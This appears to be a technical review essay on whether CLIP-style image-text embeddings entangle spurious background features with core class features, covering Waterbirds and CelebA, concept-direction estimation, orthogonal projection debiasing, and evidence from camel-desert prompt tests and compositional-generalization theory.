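# Are spurious and core features entangled in CLIP-style embeddings, and when does removing one damage the other?

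## Background: image-text embeddings, concept directions and projection

Contrastive image-text models are neural networks that turn images and text into vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. An image and a sentence describing it get embeddings that point in similar directions. The best known of these models is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Any image can be compared with any sentence by taking the dot product of their embeddings, so the models can classify or search photographs without further training.

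The models learn some incidental associations from captions on the web. For example, people mostly photograph gulls near water, so a model may classify a songbird pasted onto a lake as a waterbird. One simple fix is to find the direction in the embedding space that represents "water background" and subtract it. This works well unless that direction overlaps with the one for "waterbird", in which case subtracting it also removes part of the waterbird direction. Researchers disagree about whether the two overlap, partly because they use "entangled" to mean several different things.

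### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector. CLIP maps each vector linearly into a shared space and rescales it to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them.

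For each training batch of N image-caption pairs, the model computes a table of N × N cosines, with one row per image and one column per caption. Minimizing the loss raises the N cosines for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these captions goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question, and it averages the two cross-entropies. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Picking one caption out of 32,768 is easier if the embedding records the pond as well as the duck, and no term in the loss rewards or forbids keeping the two apart.

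To classify new images, a user writes one prompt per class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, embeds the prompts, and assigns each image to the prompt whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images. As Radford and colleagues point out, it is also a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. With two classes and prompt embeddings t₁ and t₀, the classifier assigns an image with embedding x to class 1 whenever x · (t₁ − t₀) is positive. The decision therefore depends only on the component of x along t₁ − t₀. If class 1 is "waterbird" and t₁ − t₀ points partly towards water, then water in the image counts as evidence for "waterbird".

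### Waterbirds and CelebA

A core feature is what makes an image belong to its class, such as a bird's shape and plumage. A spurious feature is an attribute that correlates with the class in the data but doesn't define it. Most experiments on the subject use two datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues prepared to study this difference (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019).

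The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. The combinations of bird type and background form four groups. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. If the two classes were equally common, the correlation ρ between the class labels and the attribute (background) labels would be 0.90. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so ρ is zero.

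CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The class is hair color, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The test set is also skewed, because researchers can't balance it by pasting one person's hair onto another. The visual cues for gender also appear on the same face as the hair, whereas a background occupies separate pixels from the object in front of it.

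Average accuracy hides failures on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class-and-attribute combination where the model does worst. They trained an image network (ResNet-50) in the standard way, and on Waterbirds it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

Zero-shot CLIP has the same problem, but it never trains on Waterbirds, so the 95% skew cannot be the cause. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.4% average and 45.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the larger of the two 2021 CLIP models tested, and 87.6% and 72.8% on CelebA. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) attributes such errors to imbalance in CLIP's pretraining data. A linear classifier trained on the same CLIP embeddings with the skewed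 labels has higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds (65.9%) but far lower on CelebA (28.3%). The Waterbirds result does not fit easily with the general finding of *From What to How* (2025), on ImageNet classes, that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do. Together, these results mean that skew can enter during pretraining and again when someone fits a classifier to the embeddings.

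### Four ways to obtain a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector in the embedding space that represents a concept. The four usual ways to get one produce different vectors.

The quickest way to get a concept direction is to embed a prompt that describes the attribute. Chuang and colleagues do this with phrases of the form "a photo of a [irrelevant attribute]". The cosine similarities between these vectors and the class prompts are all high, between 0.65 and 0.75 on Waterbirds and between 0.77 and 0.85 on CelebA. Even the mismatched pairs on Waterbirds have a similarity of about 0.65. Presumably much of this similarity would be found between any two prompts about photographs and has little to do with birds or water.

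Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's cancels what the two prompts have in common. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) ask a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, which returns phrases such as "water background" and "land background". They embed both phrases, subtract one embedding from the other, and rescale the difference to length one to get a contrast direction. This requires no images, but it depends on the text encoder placing those phrases where the image encoder places images of water and land.

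With labelled images, one can compute a concept direction without using text. For a water background, the direction is the average embedding of all images with that background minus the average of all images without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that a least-squares fit of the embeddings to a yes-or-no label gives this same difference of means. The direction depends on which images go into the averages. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, use datasets that contain the different combinations of concept values, so that the other concepts average out. In the Waterbirds training set, bird type does not average out, because by the counts above about 85% of the water images show waterbirds and about 98% of the land images show landbirds.

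The last way is to train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and use its weights, rescaled to length one. The interpretability literature calls such a vector a concept activation vector. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, a logistic regression on the embeddings.

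Classifier weights and mean differences can point in different directions even without a confounder. Suppose a concept shifts embeddings only along the horizontal axis, while unrelated variation has equal variance on both axes and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The best linear separator weights the two axes in the ratio 1 to −0.6, because subtracting some of the vertical coordinate cancels noise in the horizontal one. That weight vector lies about 31 degrees away from the concept direction, which the mean difference matches exactly. Pahde and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks (not CLIP) with artificially controlled concepts. The mean difference aligned better with the true direction at every layer they examined, although classifier weights separated the images better. Classifier weights are thus good for detecting a concept, but the mean difference is closer to what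 one wants to subtract because it describes how an embedding moves when the concept appears.

### Orthogonal projection

Given a direction v of length one, removing it means replacing each embedding x by x − (x · v)v. To remove several directions at once, put them in the columns of a matrix A and multiply the embeddings by

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for columns that are not of length one or not perpendicular to each other. Px is the nearest point to x that is perpendicular to every column of A, hence the name orthogonal projection. The method comes from earlier work on removing gender bias from word embeddings.

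Adila and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The first coordinate represents background (positive for water, negative for land), and the second represents bird type (positive for landbird, negative for waterbird). A landbird over water has the embedding (0.7, 0.3). The class embeddings are (0.4, −0.6) for waterbird and (−0.4, 0.6) for landbird, so each includes a component for the bird's usual background. The image's inner product is 0.10 with the waterbird embedding and −0.10 with the landbird embedding, so the classifier mislabels the bird as a waterbird.

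Projecting out the pure background direction (1, 0) changes the image to (0, 0.3) and the scores to −0.18 and 0.18, so the answer is right. In practice the estimated direction is rarely pure, so Adila and colleagues use (0.9, 0.1), which has a small landbird component. The projected image is then roughly (−0.02, 0.22), with scores of −0.14 and 0.14, and the answer is still right.

It looks as though the impure estimate has eaten a quarter of the bird coordinate, which fell from 0.3 to 0.22. But put a landbird over land, (−0.7, 0.3), through the same projection and its bird coordinate rises to 0.37. The average over the two backgrounds is 0.296, almost exactly where it started. So this projection destroys hardly any class information. What it does is let some background leak into the bird coordinate, to the disadvantage of landbirds on water. (The example also puts bird and background on perpendicular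 axes from the outset, which is precisely the point in dispute.)

Methods differ in which embeddings they project. Chuang and colleagues project only the text embeddings of the class prompts. Adila and colleagues project the image embeddings. Holstege and colleagues project the embeddings of the inputs and then train a new classifier on the projected embeddings.

Projecting the image embedding x, the prompt embedding t, or both gives the same inner product. P is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so (Px) · t = x · (Pt) = (Px) · (Pt). Rescaling the projected image to unit length multiplies all its class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. Rescaling the projected prompts to unit length can change the predicted class, because each class score is multiplied by its own factor.

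Text-side projection also has a side effect outside classification. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that it erases an attribute even when the prompt states it. They show that an image generator using a debiased text encoder can produce male images for "a female doctor".

Whether the classifier is retrained after the edit matters more. In zero-shot use, the classifier is frozen, so its weights come from the class prompts and are not adjusted to the edited embeddings. A refitted classifier can use any class information that survives the edit, regardless of its direction. A projection that looks harmful with a frozen classifier can therefore look harmless with a refitted one.

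### Three meanings of "entangled"

The unit vectors c and s denote the true core and spurious directions. One meaning of "entangled" is that c and s are not perpendicular. Their cosine, κ = c · s, measures this and is a property of the model. Researchers cannot observe c and s directly, so they estimate them.

Entanglement can also mean that an estimate is contaminated. An attempt to estimate the spurious direction s gives a vector proportional to s + αc, where α is the amount of the core direction c mixed in per unit of s. This can happen even when c and s are perpendicular, as in the worked example, where κ is 0 and α is 1/9. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a roughly similar formal definition, in which a vector fitted for one concept is entangled with another if every image containing the second concept scores higher along the vector than every image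 without it. Its example is a vector labelled "striped" that also encodes "red".

The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted directions separately for 40 CelebA attributes in two older image networks. They found that attributes that often occur together, such as beard and necktie, had directions that were far from perpendicular. They call this entanglement and measure it by the cosine between the estimated directions. But with κ at zero and α at 0.5, the estimated spurious direction already has a cosine of 0.45 with c, and a reader could not tell from that number alone whether the model or the fitting had produced it.

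The claim that no linear classifier can respond to one feature without the other is much stronger than the claim that their directions overlap. Even at κ = 0.9, the vector c − κs is perpendicular to s and has an inner product of 0.19 with c, so a classifier using it responds to the bird but not the water. The signal is weak and noise may swamp it, but separation is impossible in principle only when c and s lie on the same line.

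In work on concept erasure, embeddings are called linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a projection achieves this exactly when the edited embeddings have zero covariance with the concept labels. This condition determines which directions the projection removes but not the subspace it projects onto, so the edit that changes the embeddings least is generally an oblique projection, which need not move points at right angles to that subspace. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the edit but not automatically on new data, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept.

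Guardedness is also a demanding requirement when labels are correlated. In the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the bird can predict the background with 95% accuracy. An edit that removes all linear information about the background from that data must therefore alter the bird signal too, even if κ is zero and there is no estimation error.

### Three views of the overlap

One view is that the model itself mixes class and context. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, found that in an open reproduction of CLIP, the background patches of Waterbirds images match a generic bird prompt better than the patches covering the bird do. They attribute this to birds and water occurring together in web captions. A second view is that the model keeps class and context nearly perpendicular. The main evidence comes from Uselis and colleagues,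 who measured an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts in CLIP, in the similar SigLIP models and in the image-only DINO models. A third view is that the overlap arises when the directions are estimated. Holstege and colleagues argue that a classifier fitted to correlated labels will use features of the bird to predict the background, even if the model stores bird and background in perpendicular subspaces.

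## The case that the model itself mixes class and context

Most people who photograph a camel do so in a desert, and most of them caption the picture "camel" without mentioning the sand. A single image-caption pair like this doesn't show which part of the picture the word refers to. On the view that the model itself mixes class and context, the embedding of "camel" therefore picks up some desert context during pretraining, and better estimation afterwards can't remove it. Adila and colleagues give this as the reason the class embeddings in their Waterbirds example contain some background.

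### How training could put desert into "camel"

The training loss gives some idea of when this should happen. Take one caption with embedding t, and let x₊ be the embedding of its own image. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, the part of the loss that picks an image for each caption moves t in the direction

x₊ − Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ

where the sum runs over all images in the batch and pⱼ is the probability that the model currently gives to image j as the match. Early in training the pⱼ are all about equal, so the caption moves towards its own image and away from the average image. Suppose 90% of camel photographs show desert and 2% of other photographs do. The caption "camel" then gains almost as much desert (0.88 units) as camel (about 1 unit).

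As the caption's desert component grows, photographs of empty desert get a higher pⱼ and push the component back down until it settles. Its final size depends on how visible the camels are. If every photograph captioned "camel" shows an unmistakable camel, the camel component can pick out the right images alone, and the desert component shrinks to nothing. But if the camel is too small or too well hidden to detect in a fifth of them, desert is useful evidence. In a toy calculation of this case, with perpendicular features for camel and desert and one detectable camel per thousand photographs, the desert component settles at about three quarters of the size of the camel component.

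So a caption embedding that relies on the background can be the best solution to the training task, simply because the object is sometimes hard to see. This can happen even if camel and desert don't overlap in the image embeddings. In the toy calculation they are perpendicular, and only the caption embedding mixes them.

### Too many concepts for the dimensions

Crowding in the embedding space could make class and context directions overlap even if the captions were perfectly balanced. Commonly used CLIP models have 512- or 768-dimensional embeddings, and a space of N dimensions has room for only N mutually perpendicular directions. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes in passing that the world contains far more than N kinds of object. If each kind has its own direction, some of those directions can't be perpendicular.

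When there are more concepts than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, but the overlap this forces is small. For M directions in N dimensions, the Welch bound says the average squared cosine between different directions is at least (M − N)/(N(M − 1)). With 10,000 concepts in 512 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.043, and adding more concepts raises that minimum only to about 0.044. A standard argument about random directions also shows that more than 100,000 of them fit into 512 dimensions with every pairwise cosine between −0.3 and 0.3. Having more concepts than dimensions also doesn't determine which pairs overlap, so "waterbird" could be perpendicular to "water" but not to an unrelated concept such as "trombone".

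Two changes would improve the argument. The first is to account for CLIP's uneven use of its dimensions. Kang and colleagues cite earlier findings that images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, and that embeddings favor some directions even within one modality. If the concepts effectively shared 50 dimensions, the minimum typical cosine would rise to about 0.14. The second improvement is to add co-occurrence back in. When space is short, merging two concepts that nearly always appear together should do little harm, because few captions require the model to tell them apart. This predicts overlap in exactly the pairs that cause trouble, but measurements are needed to test it.

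*Is CLIP ideal?* by Kang and colleagues sets out to prove that if a CLIP-style embedding space represents basic image content correctly, it can't also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation. This is different from proving that CLIP must entangle its concepts. The proof assumes ideal encoders, unit-length embeddings and cosine scoring. It also covers only mutually exclusive object concepts, each with one representative image and one text, and assumes no more concepts than dimensions. The last assumption gives every concept room for its own axis, so the result can't support the crowding argument.

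Kang and colleagues argue that for an image of two objects to have an embedding close to both object embeddings and far from all others, that embedding must be the sum of the two, rescaled to length one. An attribute such as a color then adds its own vector to the object's. The embedding of a red car with a black ball is therefore car + ball + red + black, which is also the embedding of a black car with a red ball. One step in the proof is shaky. It assumes that the sum of all object embeddings is roughly zero because random vectors in high dimensions are spread symmetrically, but the sum of M random vectors of length one has a length of about √M. The failure the proof describes is that the embedding doesn't record which color belongs to which object. The four directions need not overlap, and an embedding that is a sum of separate parts should suit someone who wants to subtract the background.

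Their analysis does show a different connection between class and context. Since every embedding has length one, whatever else is in the picture takes up part of that length. If an embedding combines k perpendicular object directions equally, its cosine with each is 1/√k. On photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Kang and colleagues found that images with more objects had lower cosines with each object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, these cosines were about as low as those for images of random noise. A busy background can therefore lower a bird's score even if the bird and background directions don't overlap. But this dilution lowers the scores for "waterbird" and "landbird" by the same factor, so by itself it doesn't change which label scores higher.

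### Parts that are not in the picture

If the model mixes concepts that go together, an image that only suggests a concept should score about as high for it as an image that contains it. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for parts of objects. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores an image for a list of named concepts, such as "beak" or "wings", and then predicts the class from those scores. Many such models use CLIP similarities as the scores, which only makes sense if the score for "beak" depends on whether a beak is visible.

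Kazmierczak and colleagues chose a part that is typical of one class and absent from another. They then compared images of the first class with the part visible, images of the first class with it not visible, and images of the second class. The images came from ImageNet (general photographs), MonumAI (monuments) and CUB (birds), and they drew random images ten times for each combination of part and classes. The scores below are average cosines multiplied by 100.

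| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class, part absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The average score differed by less than 0.2 between images with and without the part on every dataset. It differed by 1.4 to 4.4 between classes when the part was absent from both. Images without the part scored higher than images with it in 40% to 50% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

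Kazmierczak and colleagues point out a confound that could hide a real effect of the part. Images in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, which tend to score higher. They also tried to repair the scores by giving more weight to the attention heads (components of the image encoder that collect information from different patches) whose activity coincides with the outlines of the objects. Detection improved only slightly, from 0.49–0.55 to 0.53–0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

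In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) take the finding as evidence that CLIP embeddings entangle related concepts. They add that, in a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, the score for "tail" is high even for pictures that show only a cat's face, and that the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are strongly correlated. The correlation is weak evidence, because cats and dogs have all three and cars have none, so even perfect detectors would produce correlated scores. The cat faces are stronger evidence, because the "tail" score is high when no tail is visible.

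It is unclear how far this result applies to backgrounds. A tail is part of a cat, and a caption that mentions a tail is nearly always about an animal, whereas a lake can appear in a photograph without a bird. The experiment does show that the prompt for a part is a poor measure of that part, because it mostly measures the class. If "water background" behaved the same way, subtracting it would also remove some of the waterbird. That would be contamination (α), with or without overlap (κ).

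### Averaging related prompts

If a prompt's embedding is a mixture, it may be possible to clean it, as Adila and colleagues try to do in an appendix. They suppose that the embedding of "land" mixes land with things that often appear with it, such as sky and cattle. They ask a language model for an exhaustive list of concepts related to land and average their embeddings. If each embedding is the true concept plus an independent random remainder of similar size, the remainders partly cancel, and the average of m remainders is smaller than a single one by a factor of √m.

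They first checked the method on four colors and one shape. For each, they collected 100 images from a web search, removed the bad ones by eye, and computed the images' average cosine similarity with the single prompt and with the averaged embedding. The averaged embedding scored higher in all five cases: 0.241 versus 0.237 for green, 0.240 versus 0.236 for red, 0.229 versus 0.213 for blue, 0.246 versus 0.237 for yellow, and 0.220 versus 0.214 for square.

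These gains of 2% to 8% are weaker evidence than they seem that averaging isolates the concept, because averaging shortens vectors and the cosine divides by length. If the related prompts have cosines of 0.9 with each other, the average of many of them has a length of about 0.95. If that average has the same dot product with an image as a single prompt does, its cosine with the image will be about 5% higher, whether or not the image has anything to do with the concept. Comparing the averaged "green" with pictures of red things would have shown whether the averaging isolates green.

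In the second check, which is harder to dismiss, Adila and colleagues removed "land" and "water" from the embeddings of Waterbirds images, once using the single-word embeddings and once using the averaged ones.

| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 86.6% | 29.6% |
| Single-word embeddings | 87.1% | 31.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 78.8% | 55.1% |

Directions from single words barely helped, while the averaged directions raised worst-group accuracy by another 24 points. Adila and colleagues see this as confirmation that averaging isolates the concept. The averaged embedding may instead work better because it is broader. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are forests, and a long list of land-related concepts probably includes forest, so the average may be closer to what is in the pictures.

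The fall in average accuracy is also evidence against a clean removal. The worst group has 642 of the 5,794 test images, and its gain is about 150 images. The net loss across all groups is about 480, so the other groups lost more than 600 correct answers. Some of those answers may have depended on the background, and others on features of the bird that the averaged directions also removed. The removal may also have just shifted the balance between the two classes, which could lower average accuracy because landbirds make up more than three quarters of the test set. These explanations can't be distinguished from the accuracies alone.

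If the averaging worked as intended, the model already contained a cleaner direction for land, and the impurity was in the single-word prompt. That would be evidence against the strong claim that no estimate can remove the mixture. The same paper's theory and worked example both assume that the concepts are perpendicular and that the embeddings mix them in different proportions.

Results with ALIGN, a similar model from Google, fit the mixing view better. When Adila and colleagues projected out their usual contrast directions on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose for two CLIP models and the related AltCLIP. With ALIGN, the projection reduced average accuracy from 72.0% to 56.4% and worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.6%. In a plot of ALIGN's text embeddings, they couldn't distinguish the phrases for spurious differences from the phrases for real ones, such as beak length. Plotting compresses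 hundreds of dimensions and may hide a separation, but ALIGN's text directions for class and context do seem too close together to remove one without the other. It is unknown why ALIGN differs from the other three models.

### Camel prompts and empty deserts

The most direct test uses scenes without the object. Dai and Joshi (2025), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations*, argue that CLIP's text embeddings carry associations from its pretraining data. They first described the test in 2024, on CLIP models that were already a few years old. They collected 800 to 1,000 photographs for each of eight categories: camels, cows, polar bears, pandas, deserts, pastures, glaciers and bamboo forests, and made sure that no photograph contained the thing the prompt named.

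Dai and Joshi then computed the cosines between prompts and photographs. "A photo of a camel" was closer to photographs of deserts without camels than to those of pastures, and "a photo of a cow" was closer to pastures without cows than to deserts. The polar bear and panda prompts showed the same pattern with glaciers and bamboo forests. Their box plots show the difference in both the means and the medians.

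Dai and Joshi also ran the test in reverse, with prompts for places and photographs of animals. "A photo of pasture" was much closer to photographs of cows than of camels, although they had chosen photographs without pasture. This test is less convincing because their stated rule excludes only what the prompt names. If the camels were standing in sand, the sand itself would make their photographs further from "pasture".

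As a control, Dai and Joshi used animals without such a distinctive habitat, including dogs, wolves, elephants and tigers. The prompt "a photo of a dog" showed no comparable difference between forests and deserts, so desert photographs aren't simply closer to every animal prompt. The control also limits the finding, because it suggests that only particular pairs of animal and habitat are strongly associated. For the main test, they had picked animals that people rarely photograph outside their habitat or an imitation of it.

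A high cosine between "camel" and an empty desert can be harmless for classification. Suppose "camel" has an average cosine of 0.22 with deserts and 0.18 with pastures, and "cow" has the same two values. Zero-shot classification depends only on the difference between the two prompts' cosines, which here averages zero for both landscapes. Sand would raise an image's similarity to both prompts equally, without making a cow look more like a camel.

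The relevant quantity is the product of the class contrast and the background contrast. Writing t for prompt embeddings and x for average image embeddings, it is

(t_camel − t_cow) · (x_desert − x_pasture)

Multiplied out, this equals the camel prompt's similarity to desert minus its similarity to pasture, plus the cow prompt's similarity to pasture minus its similarity to desert. Dai and Joshi found that both differences are positive, so the sum is too. For these animals, their test therefore shows an overlap, and not only an association, between the class contrast in the text embeddings and the background contrast in the image embeddings.

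The sum doesn't show how strongly the model mixes class and context. That requires a cosine, which is the sum divided by the product of the two contrasts' lengths. If those lengths were 0.6 and 0.5, a sum of 0.02 would give a cosine of 0.07, which hardly matters, but a sum of 0.10 would give 0.33, which does. The sum also comes from comparing text with images, so either encoder could be responsible. The text encoder may include desert in its embedding of "camel", or the image encoder may include some camel in its embeddings of empty desert. Testing the image embeddings alone would mean comparing the contrast between camels and cows on matched backgrounds with the contrast between empty deserts and empty pastures, without prompts.

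Someone who holds that the model mixes the features can reply that zero-shot users classify with prompts. If "waterbird" minus "landbird" leans towards water, perpendicular directions in the image embeddings won't stop a landbird on a lake from being misclassified. Biased estimation can't explain the camel result either, because Dai and Joshi fitted no classifier to correlated labels. They used the model's own prompts and photographs without the object. There is also some evidence from images. Zawish and Davy found that background patches match a bird prompt better than the bird does, and Dai and Joshi found that erasing the backgrounds in Waterbirds helps with birds in the wrong habitat.

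The reply is convincing for frozen classifiers built from prompts. The image evidence is weaker than it seems, because both findings also depend on scoring images against bird prompts. If a prompt's embedding had some water component, it would produce the same findings even if the image encoder represented birds and water in exactly perpendicular directions. Dai and Joshi attribute most of the problem to the text embeddings and recommend using image embeddings to find the directions to remove.

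## The case that class and context are nearly orthogonal and can be separated

The camel test relied on prompts, so it can't show whether the image encoder itself mixes class and context. Uselis and colleagues compared directions taken from image embeddings alone, using datasets that show, for example, many animals on the same set of backgrounds. Across more than 20 image encoders, they found that directions for different concepts are close to perpendicular on average. There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern, because they also proved that a model must keep these directions exactly perpendicular to handle unseen combinations in a certain reliable way.

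### Why reliable generalization requires perpendicular directions

In the theorem, each of k concepts (animal, background, size and so on) takes one of n values. This gives nᵏ possible combinations, far more than any training set covers. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder and one linear classifier per concept, trained on the embeddings of some combinations and then used on all of them.

Uselis and colleagues set three requirements. Divisibility means that the classifiers assign a region of the embedding space to every combination. Transferability means that classifiers trained on any permitted training set get every combination right, including those missing from that set. Stability means that, for any given input, classifiers trained on different permitted training sets give the same probabilities. Transferability implies divisibility, so divisibility adds no further constraint.

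The theorem covers concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The training set can be any set with just over half of the combinations, or one starting combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, every embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, and the shift that changes one concept is perpendicular to the shift that changes any other. Conversely, embeddings with this structure generalize to the whole grid.

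A small example shows where the right angle comes from. Two bird types and two backgrounds give four combinations. The embedding of a waterbird on water is at the origin. The shift b turns the waterbird into a landbird, and the shift g turns water into land. Both shifts have length one, and the cosine between them is κ. If the shifts are additive, a landbird on land is at b + g. On separable data, gradient descent converges towards the classifier with the widest margin. Its boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes, where each class includes the points on the line segment between any two of its examples.

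Suppose the training set has a waterbird on each background but a landbird only on land. The closest points from opposite classes are the waterbird on land, at g, and the landbird on land, at b + g. They differ by b, so the classifier scores an embedding by its inner product with b. These two birds score κ and 1 + κ, so the cut-off is halfway between, at κ + 0.5. The unseen landbird on water is at b and scores 1, which is above the cut-off only if κ is below 0.5. At κ = 0.6 the cut-off is 1.1, and the classifier mistakes the landbird on water for a waterbird.

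If the only landbird in the training set is on water instead, the classifier uses the direction b − κg. This direction is perpendicular to g, so the classifier ignores the background and classifies all four combinations correctly. At κ = 0.3, both training sets produce classifiers that make no errors. But their weight vectors are 17 degrees apart, so they give different probabilities for the same image, which violates stability. The two classifiers coincide only when κ is zero.

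The general proof uses the same geometry. In a training set built around a starting combination, only one example has the changed value of concept i, so that example must lie on the margin. Any combination can be that one example in some training set, and because of stability, all these training sets produce the same classifier. Every combination therefore lies on one of two parallel planes, and the score for concept i depends on concept i alone. So changing concept i always shifts the embedding by the same multiple of its weight vector wᵢ. This shift doesn't change the score for any other concept j, so wᵢ is perpendicular to wⱼ.

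The right angle comes from stability, since getting every combination right in the bird example only requires κ to be below 0.5. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and expect it to hold only approximately in practice, so class and context could still overlap somewhat. The theorem also describes only a model that generalizes perfectly, which CLIP does not.

There is some evidence that ordinary training pushes embeddings toward separate, nearly orthogonal concepts. Uselis and colleagues trained embeddings from scratch without images, giving each combination of concepts its own free vector and fitting the classifiers at the same time. Sums of per-concept vectors explained at least 70% of the variance in most settings, and the cosines between concepts fell as the number of concepts grew. However, these experiments used every combination, or a random sample of 100,000 when there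 were more, so they don't show what happens when class and context are strongly correlated, as when nearly every camel appears in a desert.

The same paper also weakens the argument from crowding, which gives each kind of object its own direction. The paper proves that linear classifiers need at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. In this result, "kind of animal" is one concept whose values can share a few dimensions, so a 512-dimensional embedding has room for up to 512 perpendicular concepts. In the pretrained models, the six sizes of a shape shared a single dimension. Discrete concepts such as animals and backgrounds needed more, so the saving is smaller for the kinds of concept in Waterbirds.

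### Measurements on complete grids

Uselis and colleagues used three datasets that contain every combination of their concepts. PUG-Animal has 39,168 computer-rendered images, one for each combination of 68 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three surface textures. dSprites shows simple colored shapes, and MPI3D shows objects on a robot arm. They tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, including 2025 releases such as SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and DINOv3.

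The vector for each concept value was the average embedding of all images with that value, minus the overall average. The label correlation ρ is zero on a complete grid, so this gives a much cleaner measurement of κ than Waterbirds or CelebA would.

They first measured how well a sum of per-concept vectors fits the embeddings, using R², the share of variance that the sum explains. Before computing it, they restricted the embeddings to the directions their linear classifiers used and rescaled those directions to equal variance, so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the result. The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline between 0.12 and 0.42. Every model beat the baseline on every dataset, but the sum left roughly half of the variance unexplained.

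A middling R² can mean little. In one of the paper's illustrations, a two-dimensional embedding with no information about the second of two concepts still has an R² of 0.564 after rescaling. The pretrained models' embeddings do contain information about the concepts, since linear classifiers can predict the concepts from them, but R² alone wouldn't show this.

The unexplained half of the variance limits how well a background can be subtracted. If embeddings were exact sums, moving any bird from land to water would add the same vector. In the models, this shift differs from bird to bird, so subtracting one vector removes too much from some images and too little from others. Subtracting a few more directions wouldn't fix this, because the unexplained variance was spread over many directions and none dominated.

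Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose with R² on all three datasets, and an untrained network had the lowest values of both. The trend held for training sets of 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D where accuracy was close to its ceiling. This is a correlation across models, and better-trained models may simply do better on both measures. R² also measures only the additive fit, so the correlation isn't evidence that perpendicular directions improve accuracy.

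The cosines between the concept vectors measure how close the vectors are to perpendicular, and the table gives their average absolute values. The last two rows come from ImageNet-AO, a collection of images each labelled with an adjective and a noun, many of which form unusual pairs. The collection lacks most of the possible pairs, so Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors by solving a system of linear equations instead of averaging.

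| Model and data | Values of the same concept | Values of different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, three grids | 0.53–0.55 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Untrained network, three grids | not given here | 0.32 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet-AO | 0.10 (nouns), 0.14 (adjectives) | 0.07 |
| Untrained network, ImageNet-AO | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the grids, training is clearly associated with smaller cosines between different concepts. But in ImageNet-AO, two nouns are almost as close to perpendicular as a noun and an adjective are. A low average cosine may therefore mean only that most pairs of directions in a trained embedding are nearly perpendicular (random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035), not that the model separates class from context in particular. This could explain part of the result on the grids.

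The averages could also mask pairs that overlap strongly. PUG-Animal has 4,352 pairs of an animal and a background. If 1% of them had a cosine of 0.5 and the rest had 0.10, the average would be 0.104. Camels and deserts could overlap strongly and barely change the average, so the low average is compatible with the camel test.

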